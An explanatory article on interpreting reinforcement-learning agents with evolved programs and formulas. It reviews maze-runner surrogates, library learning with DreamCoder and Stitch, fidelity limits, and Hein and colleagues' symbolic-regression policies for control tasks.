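# Explaining reinforcement-learning agents with evolved programs: methods, fidelity and limits

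## What does it mean to explain a trained agent with a program?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer system called an agent acts on an environment and learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Agents for hard tasks usually store what they have learned in a neural network, a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and it is hard to tell from those numbers why the agent acts as it does. One remedy is to find a short program that makes the same choices as the network and read that program instead. One way to search for such a program is genetic programming, which makes new programs from existing ones and keeps the better ones.

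### A maze runner and its policy

In *Unveiling the Decision-Making Process in Reinforcement Learning with Genetic Programming*, Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues (2024) worked with an agent that moves through a grid maze. At each step the agent receives the direction it is facing and a patch of 5 by 5 cells, each wall, open floor or goal. This information is the state, though strictly it is only an observation because the rest of the maze stays hidden. The agent then takes one of three actions: go forward, turn left or turn right. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward, which in this maze is nonzero only when the agent finds the exit.

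What the agent learns to make large is the return, the sum of the rewards over a run. Most methods discount later rewards. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual definition, with a discount rate γ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

Suppose the exit pays 1 and γ is 0.9. A run that reaches the exit on its tenth action has a return of 0.9⁹, about 0.39, and a run that needs twenty actions has a return of about 0.14. So the discount alone makes the shorter route better.

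The policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. It may name a single action or give each action a probability. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, write as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where π is the policy and the average runs over starting states, chance events in the environment and any randomness in the policy itself.

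For a tiny maze, one could write the policy as a table with one line per state. Here, walls, open floor and at most one goal can fill a 5 by 5 patch in hundreds of millions of ways. A real maze produces only a fraction of these, but the table would still be far too long to read. A neural network avoids the table by computing a score for every action from the state.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) only partly explains how a trained network steers through mazes towards a piece of cheese. The network is small by current standards, with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. Even so, at the one point the researchers examined, about halfway through, it computes 32,768 intermediate values for every decision. Those values fall into 128 channels, and the researchers found eleven that follow the position of the cheese.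 They could often send the agent to a spot they chose by overwriting a single value. But moving the cheese itself steered the agent more reliably than any of their edits, which suggests that the network has other cheese-finding machinery they had not located.

### Breeding a program

Now take a program for the maze runner, lightly adapted from an example that Eberhardinger and colleagues give:

```
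(if (eq-obj? goal (get map 1 0))
    left
    forward)
```

Genetic programming represents a program such as "if the goal is in cell (1, 0) of the patch, turn left; otherwise go forward" as a tree, in this case one with nine nodes. The `if` is the root, and it has three branches: the condition, the action to take when the condition holds, and the action to take when it fails. The condition branches into the object to look for and the cell to look in. The functions and values that may appear in the tree form a small domain-specific language, from which the search builds every candidate program. Whoever designs this language decides a good deal about the explanation in advance, because no program can refer directly to a dead end, for example, if the language has no term for one.

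The search begins with a population of random programs. To make one, the algorithm picks an item that returns an action, such as `left` or an `if`, and fills each empty slot with a random item of the right type until no slots remain. Nearly all of these programs are useless. The algorithm runs each one and scores the result to get the program's fitness. When the aim is to explain an existing agent, fitness measures how many of the agent's recorded decisions the program reproduces. The program above never turns right, so it reproduces none of the agent's recorded right turns.

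Selection determines which programs become parents. In tournament selection, the algorithm draws a few programs at random and picks the fittest. Because only the ranking matters, a program that wins by a wide margin gets no more offspring than one that wins narrowly, which keeps one early success from filling the population with its copies. A mediocre program still occasionally becomes a parent, when the others drawn with it are worse.

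Two operations make new programs from the parents. Mutation replaces a randomly chosen part with a random new part of the same type. It might change the 0 in the example to a 3, so that the program checks a different cell, or replace `left` with `right`. Crossover swaps parts between two parents. Suppose the other parent is "if a wall is directly ahead, turn right, otherwise go forward". If crossover replaces `forward` in the example with this whole program, the child turns left when the goal is in cell (1, 0); otherwise, it turns right if a wall is directly ahead and goes forward if not. The cycle of scoring, selecting and varying repeats until a program is good enough or time runs out. Success isn't guaranteed, and two runs with different random numbers can end in different programs.

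Evolved programs also tend to grow without becoming much better. Researchers noticed in the early 1990s that after some number of generations, the average program starts to grow quickly while fitness hardly improves, and they named this bloat. One of several competing explanations is that crossover can replace code that has no effect with something larger without harming the program, so programs grow without losing fitness. The common remedy is to subtract a penalty for size from the fitness. Bloat wastes computing time, but the more serious problem is that it can make an explanation misleading. A fragment such as "if there is a wall in cell (4, 4), go forward, otherwise go forward" changes nothing, but a reader will naturally assume that the cell affects what the agent does.

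Bai and colleagues distinguish genetic programming from other evolutionary methods because it searches among programs, treating them as data during crossover and mutation and running them to measure their fitness. Other evolutionary methods do not produce anything readable by themselves. Evolution strategies, for example, adjust long lists of real numbers, typically the weights of a neural network. Bai and colleagues also report that genetic programming is mainly used in reinforcement learning to build readable policies directly, not to explain an agent that has already been trained.

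### Describing an agent or replacing it

Programs like those Eberhardinger and colleagues evolve are surrogates, meant to reproduce the choices of an existing agent. A replacement policy is a readable program evolved to earn reward itself, regardless of what any other agent does. The two kinds of program can look identical, and the literature calls both interpretable, so readers can easily attribute the merits of one to the other.

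Suppose a maze's corridor splits into two mirror-image arms that meet again at the exit. The trained agent turns left at the junction, while a replacement policy evolved only for reward turns right. Both reach the exit in the same number of actions, so their returns are equal. But someone who used the replacement to explain the agent would predict the wrong turn at the junction and at every bend after it. They would also expect the agent to get through if the left arm collapsed.

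In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) treat it as well known that the several optimal policies for one objective typically visit different states or take different actions. *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (2022) proves that every maze with *k* obstacles in *d* dimensions has an optimal policy in the form of a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests ending in an action, whose depth is of order log *k* + 2^*d*. This theorem does not describe any trained agent. The cheese-seeking network that Mini and colleagues studied sometimes ignores the cheese and heads for the top-right corner, where the cheese always lay during training. An optimal tree for the same maze would go straight to the cheese, so it would not explain why the network heads for the corner.

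A replacement policy has an advantage where it can do the job, because the program is the policy and there is no hidden network for it to misrepresent. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) takes this approach with ProRL, a method that produces readable programs for making scheduling decisions. A surrogate is for cases where the network keeps making the decisions and someone wants to know what it is doing. The surrogate program is then separate from the network, and the two may behave differently.

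A second choice is how much of the agent to explain. Suppose the maze runner has just turned left. Under the nine-node program, it did so because the goal was in cell (1, 0). But the one-word program `left` reproduces that decision equally well, as does any program that tests for an irrelevant wall and happens to return `left`. Matching a single decision is therefore almost no evidence of the reason for it. As the number of decisions to reproduce grows, fewer programs fit, and a match becomes stronger evidence. An explanation of the whole policy must give the agent's action in every state, including states that nobody recorded. Eberhardinger and colleagues fit their programs to stretches of a run, which cover more than a single decision but less than the whole policy, and they describe a program for the complete policy as a future goal.

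### Where evolved programs stand among other explanations

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026; first published in 2025) is the broadest overview of the field, covering more than 250 papers published up to 2024. Saulières sorts methods by whether they explain a policy, a particular sequence of steps, or a single action. Among methods that explain policies, he counts 88 works on interpretable policies. He divides these using the same distinction as above, with 54 works in which the policy is readable by design and 34 in which a readable surrogate imitates an opaque policy.

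| Form of the policy | Readable by design | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10 | 17 |
| Hierarchy of sub-policies | 20 | 0 |
| Rules | 12 | 2 |
| Graph | 5 | 9 |
| Program | 3 | 5 |
| Equation | 4 | 2 |

The surrogates listed by form add up to 35, one more than the stated total. Decision trees are the most common form, equations are the rarest, and programs are nearly as rare. Only a few of these works use evolution, more often for equations than for programs. The counts give a rough picture of where researchers have put their effort. The list of programs omits the maze study by Eberhardinger and colleagues, for example, and newer work such as ProRL falls after the cut-off.

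The remaining policy-level methods do not produce a readable policy. Saulières counts 49 works that make the agent's environment readable, for example by grouping raw states into a few that people can describe, and ten that offer visual tools. Another 29 summarise the policy, some by picking out short clips of important moments in the agent's behaviour and others by using a technique named SHAP to score how much each feature of the state contributes to the choice of action. A clip shows what the agent did but gives no rule. A list of scores may put "wall ahead" at the top, but it doesn't show how that feature combines with the others to produce a turn. A program specifies how the features combine, and much of its appeal is that anyone can test it by running it on a new state and checking whether the agent does the same.

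Methods other than evolution can also produce programs and rules. Inductive logic programming, an older symbolic technique, learns if-then rules in formal logic from examples and background knowledge. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) applies it to trained agents. The questions below apply equally to its rules and to evolved programs.

### Three tests

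A program's fidelity is how closely its actions match the agent's in the same states. The result applies only to the states compared.

Matching an agent's actions does not show that a program depends on what the agent depends on. In the training mazes of the cheese-seeking network, "go to the cheese" and "go to the top-right corner" lead to nearly the same moves, so records from those mazes would support either program. The two programs choose different moves once someone moves the cheese.

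Gross and colleagues showed that neural networks can behave identically but differ in their inner workings. They computed the best decisions for a simulated taxi that must complete five jobs without running out of fuel, then trained 100 networks to imitate those decisions, each from a different random start. They worked out every situation each network could bring about and its probability, so the comparison was exact rather than based on a sample of trips. Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically. The researchers then ranked the ten input features by how strongly a small change in each would alter a network's output, and the rankings differed between networks. Fuel came second in some and third in others, and the taxi's horizontal position ranged from second to fourth. When they tested five of these networks with seven jobs instead of five, one still finished every time, one finished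 with probability 0.94, one with probability 0.18, and two never finished.

Such rankings are a crude measure of what a network relies on, and the experiment does not establish that the differences in ranking caused the failures. It also compares networks with each other rather than a program with a network. Still, a surrogate program can hardly be in a better position than the 82 networks. They had the same training data and form and agreed in every situation that could arise in the original task, but their agreement did not carry over to a slightly longer one.

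Writing a policy as a program does not guarantee that a person can follow it. *Scheduling That Speaks* acknowledges that large programs are hard for people to understand in practice. It also proves that allowing deeper programs gives stronger policies, and its experiments stop at a depth of four. Even the shallow tree that is the best policy in the maze theorem can be hard to grasp as a whole, because a tree of depth ten can have 1,024 endpoints. Anyone can trace the ten tests that lead to one particular turn, but it is harder to hold the whole tree in mind and predict what the agent will do in a new part of the maze.

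## How is a program evolved to reproduce an agent's recorded decisions?

The first step is to record the agent's decisions. Eberhardinger and colleagues trained a maze-running agent, ran it through a medium-sized maze with exactly one route between any two cells, and recorded each decision as a state-action pair. They then searched for programs that reproduce sequences of consecutive decisions, starting with sequences of three.

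Evolving a program directly for reward would not have required a trained agent, but it would probably have failed in this maze. It gives no reward before the exit, and a random program that sees only a small patch almost never gets out. Nearly every program in the first population would score zero, so there would be almost no basis for selection. With recorded decisions, programs can be scored on how well they match the agent long before any of them can solve the maze.

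During the search, the algorithm runs each candidate program on the recorded states and compares its outputs with the recorded actions. It never carries out the program's actions, so the program's mistakes cannot lead to states the agent did not visit.

### The language and its types

Every program is built from blocks in a small language modelled on Lisp, a programming language whose code is a nested list and therefore already a tree. Each block has a type that fixes its input and output.

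| Building block | Needs | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| `left`, `right`, `forward` | nothing | an action |
| `wall`, `empty`, `goal` | nothing | a kind of object |
| `get` | the patch and two whole numbers | the cell at that position |
| `get-game-obj` | a cell | the kind of object in it |
| `eq-obj?` | a cell and a kind of object | true or false |
| `eq-direction?` | the agent's direction and a compass direction | true or false |
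| `not`, `and`, `or` | one or two true-or-false values | true or false |
| `if` | a true-or-false value and two alternatives | one of the alternatives |

The remaining blocks are the patch itself, the agent's direction, the four compass directions and the whole numbers from 0 to 5.

Types prevent the search from producing meaningless programs, such as one that compares a left turn with a wall. Eberhardinger and colleagues made the types stricter than this requires, so that the first input of `eq-obj?` must be a cell of the patch. This rules out the test "is a wall a wall?", which is always true and would only lengthen the program. The search can still produce redundant code, such as an `if` with the same action in both branches.

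The language also has no loops or memory. A program computes its action from only the current patch and direction, so if the agent acted differently in two states where these were the same, no program in this language could reproduce both decisions.

Mutation and crossover must also keep the program correctly typed. If mutation replaces a block with one that takes the same input types, as when `and` becomes `or`, the branches below it stay in place. If `eq-obj?` becomes `and`, the algorithm discards the old branches and grows new ones, because `and` takes two true-or-false values, while `eq-obj?` takes a cell and an object. Crossover swaps a branch only for one that returns the same type.

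The settings combine heavy mutation with strong selection for the best programs. Each block has a 50% chance of mutation, so on average mutation picks four or five of the nine blocks in the example program from the previous section. Each tournament draws 100 of the 1,000 programs in the population, so one of the ten best programs wins nearly two tournaments out of three.

### What one more sequence is worth

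A program earns credit only for sequences that it reproduces from start to finish. If it matches nine decisions out of ten and misses the last, that sequence counts for nothing. The full fitness formula also charges for size:

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{1 + N - \text{solved} + w \cdot \text{size}}$$

Here *N* is the number of sequences, *solved* is the number that the program reproduces, *size* is the number of building blocks it uses (which Eberhardinger and colleagues call production rules), and *w* is a weight that they set to 0.025. They describe *N* as the number of state-action pairs, but the formula subtracts whole sequences from it. This does not affect which programs survive, because *N* is the same for all of them and a tournament uses only their ranking.

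If a program of 12 rules solves 60 of 100 sequences, the denominator is 1 + 40 + 0.3 = 41.3, and the fitness is about 0.024. A program of 52 rules that solves 61 has the same denominator, 1 + 39 + 1.3, so solving one more sequence offsets 40 more rules.

The length penalty is lenient. Mutation might wrap an existing program in one more test, such as "if there is a wall in cell (3, 2), turn left, otherwise do as before", which adds eight rules. A program could add four tests like this to solve a single extra sequence and still score higher. The penalty does remove code that has no effect, because the shorter of two programs that solve equally many sequences always ranks higher. It does much less to discourage special cases that fit only one recording.

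### Starting short

Long sequences are difficult because credit is all-or-nothing. A random program has almost no chance of reproducing 35 decisions in a row, and one that fails at the second decision gets the same score as one that fails at the last. Eberhardinger and colleagues therefore use a curriculum, which starts with easier, shorter sequences and moves to longer ones. The search begins with sequences of three decisions and lengthens them once the population reproduces 95% of the data, or after ten generations if it doesn't reach that level. It ends when no program can reproduce any of the data.

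Short sequences are easy partly because some are trivial, such as those in which the agent walked straight ahead, which the one-word program `forward` solves. The curriculum is useful because the population carries over as the sequences get longer, so the search for a program that reproduces 20 decisions starts from programs that already did well on slightly shorter sequences.

The curriculum comes from an earlier study, *Learning of Generalizable and Interpretable Knowledge in Grid-Based Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi, 2023), which explained the maze runner and two small video-game agents with programs found by other kinds of search. The simplest, enumeration, tries programs in order from most to least probable. That search started over each time the sequences got longer, and the 2024 study used genetic programming instead, largely to avoid this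 repeated work.

### A library of reusable functions

The idea of letting the language grow during the search also came from the 2023 study. If many successful programs contain the same fragment, the algorithm can name the fragment and add it to the language as a new building block. This is called library learning. Eberhardinger and colleagues implemented it in 2023 by adapting DreamCoder, a system that learns to solve families of small programming problems.

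*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a cycle of three phases. In the wake phase, the system searches for programs that solve its current tasks, trying the most probable candidates first. In the abstraction phase, it rewrites the successful programs in many equivalent ways, looks for parts they share, and adds a part to its library if that reduces the combined length of the library and the programs. In the dreaming phase, it trains a neural network on programs it has already found and on random programs built from the library. The network learns to predict which building blocks a new task is likely to need, and these predictions guide the search in the next wake phase.

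A library shortens the search because it makes programs shorter, and the number of candidate programs grows exponentially with their length. If each slot in a program can take any of five blocks, there are about two million possible programs of nine blocks. If three new functions raise the choice to eight blocks per slot but cut the program to three blocks, there are only 512. The most striking example from Ellis and colleagues is a program that sorts a list of numbers. With the learned library it needs five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. In the original language it takes 32 calls, and they estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it.

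DreamCoder's abstraction phase has to handle a very large number of equivalent programs. In one example, a few small programs have about 10¹⁴ equivalent rewritings within the system's limits. A compact data structure makes it possible to handle them, but the memory and time required still grow quickly. Eberhardinger and colleagues therefore replaced this part of DreamCoder with a tool called Stitch for the 2024 study.

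Stitch builds a shared function piece by piece, without rewriting the programs. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with three arithmetic programs that each add 3 to a product somewhere. Stitch starts with a single hole and gradually fills it in, reaching "3 plus something" and later "3 plus something times something", which fits one place in each program. A finished function's score is roughly its size multiplied by the number of places where it fits, so a good function is general enough to recur and specific enough to shorten the code each time.

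Stitch is fast because filling a hole in a half-finished function can never add to the places where the function matches. From those places, Stitch can calculate an upper limit on the score of any function built by filling the remaining holes. If that limit is below the best score so far, Stitch drops that whole branch of the search. On DreamCoder's own test problems, Bowers and colleagues measured a speed-up of three to four orders of magnitude and a hundredfold saving in memory, with libraries of mostly equal or better quality. However, Stitch compares programs as written, so it doesn't recognize when two differently written fragments do the same thing.

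In the maze study, the first five functions that Stitch extracted include these two, in which `#0` marks an input:

```
fn_1 = (if #0 left forward)
fn_3 = (eq-obj? (get #0 2 1) wall)
```

Cell (2, 1) lies directly in front of the agent, so `fn_3` checks whether there is a wall in front. The other function, `fn_1`, makes the agent turn left if a given condition holds and go forward otherwise. Together they make a complete program, `(fn_1 (fn_3 map))`, which turns the agent left if there is a wall in front and otherwise moves it forward. The program uses three building blocks instead of the nine needed in the original language, which lowers its size penalty from 0.225 to 0.075. Both versions behave the same way, but a reader of the short one has to look up two definitions, so the size in the fitness formula understates the work of reading a program that relies on the library.

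This program also shows that a very simple rule can be enough to solve a sequence. It handles straight corridors and left-hand bends, but at a right-hand bend it turns left, meets another wall, turns left again and goes back the way it came. It can still get full credit for any recorded sequence in which the agent turned left whenever it faced a wall and otherwise went forward.

Eberhardinger and colleagues claim more than the method supports when they present the library as a set of high-level concepts that the agent has learned. Stitch finds code that recurs in the programs, and the language they are written in can test little besides the contents of cells. A test for a wall in front would probably appear in programs for almost any maze runner, whatever its network computes.

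Library learning usually helped on sequences of length 10 to 80 but made the results worse on longer ones. On short sequences, the search reproduced almost 10 percentage points more of the data with a library than without one. Without a limit on the number of functions in the library, the search did not reach length 45, so the researchers capped the number at five and admitted only functions with fewer than ten rules.

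Their explanation is that new functions act as shortcuts to programs that are good for the moment but hard to improve, and that functions extracted from short sequences may be useless for long ones. They did not test either idea separately. New functions may also make each existing block less likely to be drawn. In the original language, four blocks return an action (the three actions and `if`). Adding `fn_1` lowers the chance of randomly drawing `right` from one in four to one in five, and `fn_1` can only turn left or go forward.

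### Reading the program back

After finding a program, Eberhardinger and colleagues show which parts of the maze it depends on. They run it on a recorded state, log every function call with its inputs, and highlight the cells those calls read. A person then sees the agent's view at each step with a few cells marked in yellow.

The 2023 study gives a full example, a program found by DreamCoder that reproduces 24 consecutive decisions of the maze runner. On the page it is hard going, with thirteen lines of library functions nested inside one another. Worked through by hand, it comes down to a short rule:

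- If there is a wall directly ahead, turn left.
- If the cell ahead, cell (1, 0) and cell (0, 3) are all open floor, turn left as well.
- Otherwise go forward.

Oddly, when the agent faces direction 3, the program requires the goal in cell (0, 3) instead of open floor. No branch of the program turns right, so the agent cannot have turned right in any of those 24 steps.

The same example shows a weakness in the highlighting. With a wall directly ahead, the program turns left whatever cell (0, 3) contains, but the cell is still marked because the program reads it before checking for the wall. The yellow cells are all the cells the program read, which may include some that didn't affect its decision. To find only those that did, one could change each cell in turn and rerun the program, which takes very little time for a program this small. The highlighting doesn't show whether the network relies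 on any of these cells, and Eberhardinger and colleagues warn that programs found for short sequences can give a wrong explanation.

### How long the search takes

To compare running times, the researchers gave every method the same sequences, with lengths from three to nine, and timed each method until it could move on to length ten. They used the 2023 curriculum, which requires a method to reproduce only 10% of the sequences before moving on. Genetic programming took 13.67 minutes in total. The table splits the published times by type of work, in minutes.

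| Method | Finding programs | Training a network | Library learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic programming | 8.9 | none | 4.7 | 13.7 |
| Enumeration | 70.9 | none | 137.0 | 208.0 |
| DreamCoder | 70.9 | 87.1 | 137.0 | 295.1 |
| CodeT5 | 73.4 | 427.3 | none | 500.7 |
| CodeT5 with a library | 73.4 | 427.3 | 32.9 | 533.5 |

CodeT5 is a language model trained on computer code. It ran on four processor cores and a graphics card, while the first three methods ran on four cores.

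Genetic programming is 15 times as fast as enumeration, the fastest alternative, but evolution accounts for only part of the speedup. Enumeration spent two thirds of its 208 minutes on DreamCoder's slow library learning, while genetic programming used the faster Stitch. Excluding library learning, genetic programming is eight times as fast.

The stopping rules widen that gap. Enumeration runs until it has a program for every sequence or reaches a twelve-minute limit, which it always reached from length five onwards. Genetic programming could stop once it had programs for 10% of the sequences. Eberhardinger and colleagues give a worst case of 136.7 minutes, for a search that needs all ten generations at every length. That is exactly ten times the measured total, which implies that one generation was enough each time. Ten generations would bring the time spent finding programs to about 89 minutes,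 more than enumeration's 71. The study therefore shows that genetic programming finds usable programs quickly on cheap hardware, but not that it searches faster than enumeration when both have to do the same amount of work.

A less debatable advantage is simplicity. The genetic programming system has 1,247 lines of code, against more than 57,000 for DreamCoder.

The figures for the language model are now dated. CodeT5 was released in 2021, and the researchers had to train it on 50,000 random programs before it could write in the maze language, then train it again at every new length. Even 50,000 was probably too few, since they cite work that used a million programs to teach a model a simpler language. In *From Code to Play* (Eberhardinger, Goodman and colleagues, 2024), general-purpose language models wrote game-playing programs in ordinary Python from a description of the game. *Mutation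 Without Variation* (2026) uses language models to vary programs in a typed grid-world language much like the maze runner's.

### How much of the agent's behaviour the programs reproduce

For sequences of up to about 35 decisions, genetic programming reproduced fewer of the agent's sequences than DreamCoder and enumeration did, but more than the language models. For longer sequences it reproduced the most, and it still reproduced some at about twice the length at which DreamCoder stopped reproducing any. These results are averages over ten runs with different random starts.

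The way the methods search may explain this pattern. A small program often fits a short sequence, and enumeration will find it by trying small programs in order. Longer sequences usually need larger programs, and there are far too many of those to try in twelve minutes. Genetic programming can miss a small program that enumeration would find, but at length 50 it starts from a population already evolved on all the shorter lengths.

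It would be natural to read these results as the performance of a single program, so that 60% at length ten would mean one program that reproduces 60 sequences out of 100. That is almost certainly wrong. The fitness formula does apply to one program at a time. For the reported accuracy, however, Eberhardinger and colleagues refer back to the definition in their 2023 study, which counts a sequence as solved if *any* program in a set reproduces it:

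$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{sequences that at least one program in the set reproduces}}{\text{all sequences}}$$

The set contains every program that the method produced. The comparison with the other methods also makes sense only on this reading. The language model, for instance, writes 100 candidate programs for each sequence, and nobody expects one of them to cover the rest. The researchers don't specify whether the set for genetic programming is the final population of 1,000 or every successful program from the whole search.

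This affects how well the results explain the agent. An accuracy of 60% on 100 sequences could come from one program that solves 60 of them, which would be a compact description of much of the agent's behaviour, or from 60 programs that solve one each, which would be closer to a catalogue of recordings. The published accuracy is an upper limit on any single program's sequence agreement (the share of sequences it reproduces without error), and the study does not report how far below that limit the best program falls.

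High accuracy means that a method can usually find a program that fits a sequence it has already seen. It does not predict how the program would do on new decisions. The language model receives each test sequence, including the agent's actions, before it writes its candidate programs, and enumeration checks its candidates against the sequence it is trying to explain.

Eberhardinger and colleagues did not extract a program for the agent's complete policy. Their longest sequences contain roughly 100 decisions, whereas complete runs in the environments of the 2023 study can last up to 1,000 steps. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) later extracted whole policies by using rule induction instead of evolution. It turns a trained agent into an ordered list of rules in the logic language Prolog. When it is impossible to list every state the agent can reach, the method lets the rules control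 the agent, records the states they lead to, and adds the trained agent's choices in those states to the data for the next round.

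## Can a short formula stand in for an agent that outputs numbers?

The maze runner chooses among three actions, so a program either matches its choice or does not. Many other agents control machines, and their actions are numbers, such as the force to apply to a cart. If the agent pushes with 3.0 newtons and a program pushes with 2.9, a search that credits only exact matches would reject the program even though it is close. Genetic programming therefore has to measure how far each candidate's output is from the agent's. The task becomes symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits numerical data, here the agent's states and actions.

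### Fitting a formula to a policy

The search takes *n* recorded states and the agent's action in each, and it usually scores a formula *f* by its mean squared error:

$$E(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(s_i) - a_i\right)^2$$

Squaring the errors makes one error of 2 newtons count as much as four errors of 1 newton. If the agent outputs several numbers at once, each usually gets its own formula.

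The most instructive test of such formulas is in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2017; journal version 2018). The formulas can use the four arithmetic operations, comparisons, "and", "or", "if", the absolute value and tanh, which maps any number to one between -1 and 1. These functions take state variables and constants as inputs, and the constants start as random numbers between -20 and 20.

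A formula with the right shape can still score badly if its constants are wrong. In every generation, the algorithm therefore copies some of the best formulas and slightly changes their constants, typically by about a tenth of their value. It keeps the best copy only if it scores better than the original. The algorithm also simplifies formulas, for example by replacing 2 + 3 with 5, which frees space in trees that can be at most five levels deep.

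To measure complexity, Hein and colleagues add up a weight for every element of the formula:

| Element | Weight |
|---|---|
| Variable or constant | 1 |
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication | 1 |
| Division | 2 |
| "And", "or", tanh, absolute value | 4 |
| "If" | 5 |

The formula 2*v* + 0.5*x*, where *v* is a velocity and *x* a position, has two constants, two variables, two multiplications and one addition, so its complexity is 7. Wrapping it in tanh adds 4, for a total of 11. These weights come from Eureqa, a commercial program for symbolic regression, and engineers can change them to reflect what they find easy to read. PySR, another evolutionary program for symbolic regression, counts every element as 1, according to *SymTorch* (2026), so the tanh formula would have a complexity of 8 there. Complexities from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same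 weights.

The maze study subtracted a fixed penalty for size from a program's score, so an extra element raised the score only if it improved accuracy by more than a preset amount. Hein and colleagues instead keep the best formula at each level of complexity. Suppose the search has found formulas of complexity 3, 7, 9 and 11, with errors of 0.30, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.09. The formula of complexity 9 is dropped because the one of complexity 7 is both simpler and more accurate. The other three form a Pareto front, a set in which no formula can be made simpler or more accurate without getting worse in the other respect. An engineer can then choose among them, knowing that going from complexity 7 to 11 reduces the error by only 0.01.

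### Copying the network or learning the task

Hein and colleagues were thinking of industrial plants such as gas and wind turbines, where trying out a bad policy is expensive or dangerous. So they did all their training on a learned model, a set of neural networks that predict how the system will respond to an action. For the two simpler of their three tasks, they fitted the model to 10,000 recorded steps of random actions.

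They trained a neural policy on this model to earn a high return, then evolved formulas in two ways. The first method, imitation, evolved formulas to reproduce the neural policy's recorded actions in the states it visited on the model. The second method ran each candidate formula on the model from a fixed set of starting states and used its return as its fitness, without using the neural policy. They ran each method ten times per task and tested the resulting formulas on the actual simulated system from new starting states.

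| | Mountain car | Cart-pole | Industrial benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers the policy receives | 2 | 4 | 180 |
| Numbers it outputs | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Complexity of the neural policy | 1,581 | 2,471 | 43,617 |
| Penalty of the neural policy on the learned model | 41.0 | 27.1 | 165.5 |
| Imitation compared with evolving for return | nearly as good | clearly worse | breaks down |

The penalty is the negated return, so lower is better. The complexities look very large for such small networks. The mountain-car network has only two hidden layers of ten neurons each, but writing it as a tree means repeating every first-layer neuron inside each second-layer neuron that uses it.

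In mountain car, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first rock back and forth to gain momentum. The simplest policy on the Pareto front is a single symbol, the car's velocity. It pushes the car in whichever direction it is already moving, which is enough to reach the top. More complex formulas get there faster. From complexity 5 upwards, the median penalty on the learned model was 41.8, compared with 41.0 for the network. With the discount that Hein and colleagues used, this difference amounts to roughly two extra steps on a drive of about 63 steps. Imitation did almost as well on this task, though the formulas evolved for return were slightly better on average at every complexity.

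The two methods gave different results on cart-pole, where the policy pushes a cart left or right with up to 10 newtons, 40 times a second, to keep a hinged pole upright. The ten runs that evolved formulas for return produced very similar formulas, which used the same state variables in nearly the same proportions and often differed only by a factor that multiplied a whole expression. The formulas from the imitation runs varied much more. On the actual cart-pole, they also had higher penalties at almost every complexity, and those penalties varied more from run to run.

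The industrial benchmark simulates difficulties found in real plants. Actions have delayed and random effects, and part of the state is hidden, so the policy receives six readings from each of the last 30 steps. It adjusts three controls to keep the plant's consumption plus three times its wear low. Imitating the neural policy led to what Hein and colleagues call a "complete performance breakdown". Formulas evolved for return outperformed even the neural policy from complexity 11 upwards, with about one four-thousandth of its complexity.

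Insufficient search is unlikely to have caused the breakdown, because the imitation runs used populations ten times as large as the runs that evolved formulas for return, on all three tasks. Hein and colleagues concluded that imitation works only for small, simple problems and gives unstable, unsatisfactory policies for harder ones.

### Why the copies failed

A low average error does not guarantee a good return, because some errors affect the return far more than others. Suppose a mountain-car network always pushes with full force, 1 or -1, in the direction of motion. One formula always pushes in the right direction but with half the force, so its mean squared error is 0.25. Another matches the network in 95% of the recorded states and pushes with full force in the wrong direction in the rest, so its error is 0.20. Symbolic regression would select the second formula. But if its wrong pushes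 come when the car is barely moving, they cancel every small movement and the car never leaves the valley. The half-strength formula would still build up momentum, but more slowly.

The same gap appears when the formula describes a system instead of a policy. In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026), the formula that best fitted the system's momentary rates of change had a complexity of 30, but a formula of complexity 23 matched the data better in simulations of whole trajectories.

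The network may also be hard to write as a short formula. Hein and colleagues thought the wide scatter of the cart-pole copies might mean that the network's output was highly nonlinear. Training optimizes a network's return, not its smoothness, so its output can have bends that barely affect the return. A formula evolved to imitate the network still has to use some of its limited complexity to fit them. Dhar, Fong and Motani (2025) provide some support for this from ordinary prediction problems. Across 20 datasets and 50 trials, formulas copied from networks trained to be smooth were significantly more accurate than formulas copied from standard networks. They did not test agents, where copying is harder because a copy's small errors can lead it into states the network never visited.

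On the learned cart-pole model, the neural policy had a slightly lower penalty than the typical formula evolved for return, but on the actual cart-pole, the median formula of complexity 11 or above did better than the network. Hein and colleagues infer that the network had exploited errors in the learned model. If a model wrongly predicts that some odd combination of settings is harmless, a network with many adjustable numbers can learn to rely on that combination, while a formula of complexity 11 can encode few such exceptions.

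This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Hein and colleagues compared ten runs of evolved formulas with a single network per task, and another network might have transferred better. A more direct check would be to find the states where the learned model was wrong and see whether the network steered towards them.

Even if the inference is right, it explains why the evolved formulas beat the network but not why the copies failed. An exact copy would have earned the same return as the network. The copies on the industrial benchmark were far from usable, so the copying must have lost something important.

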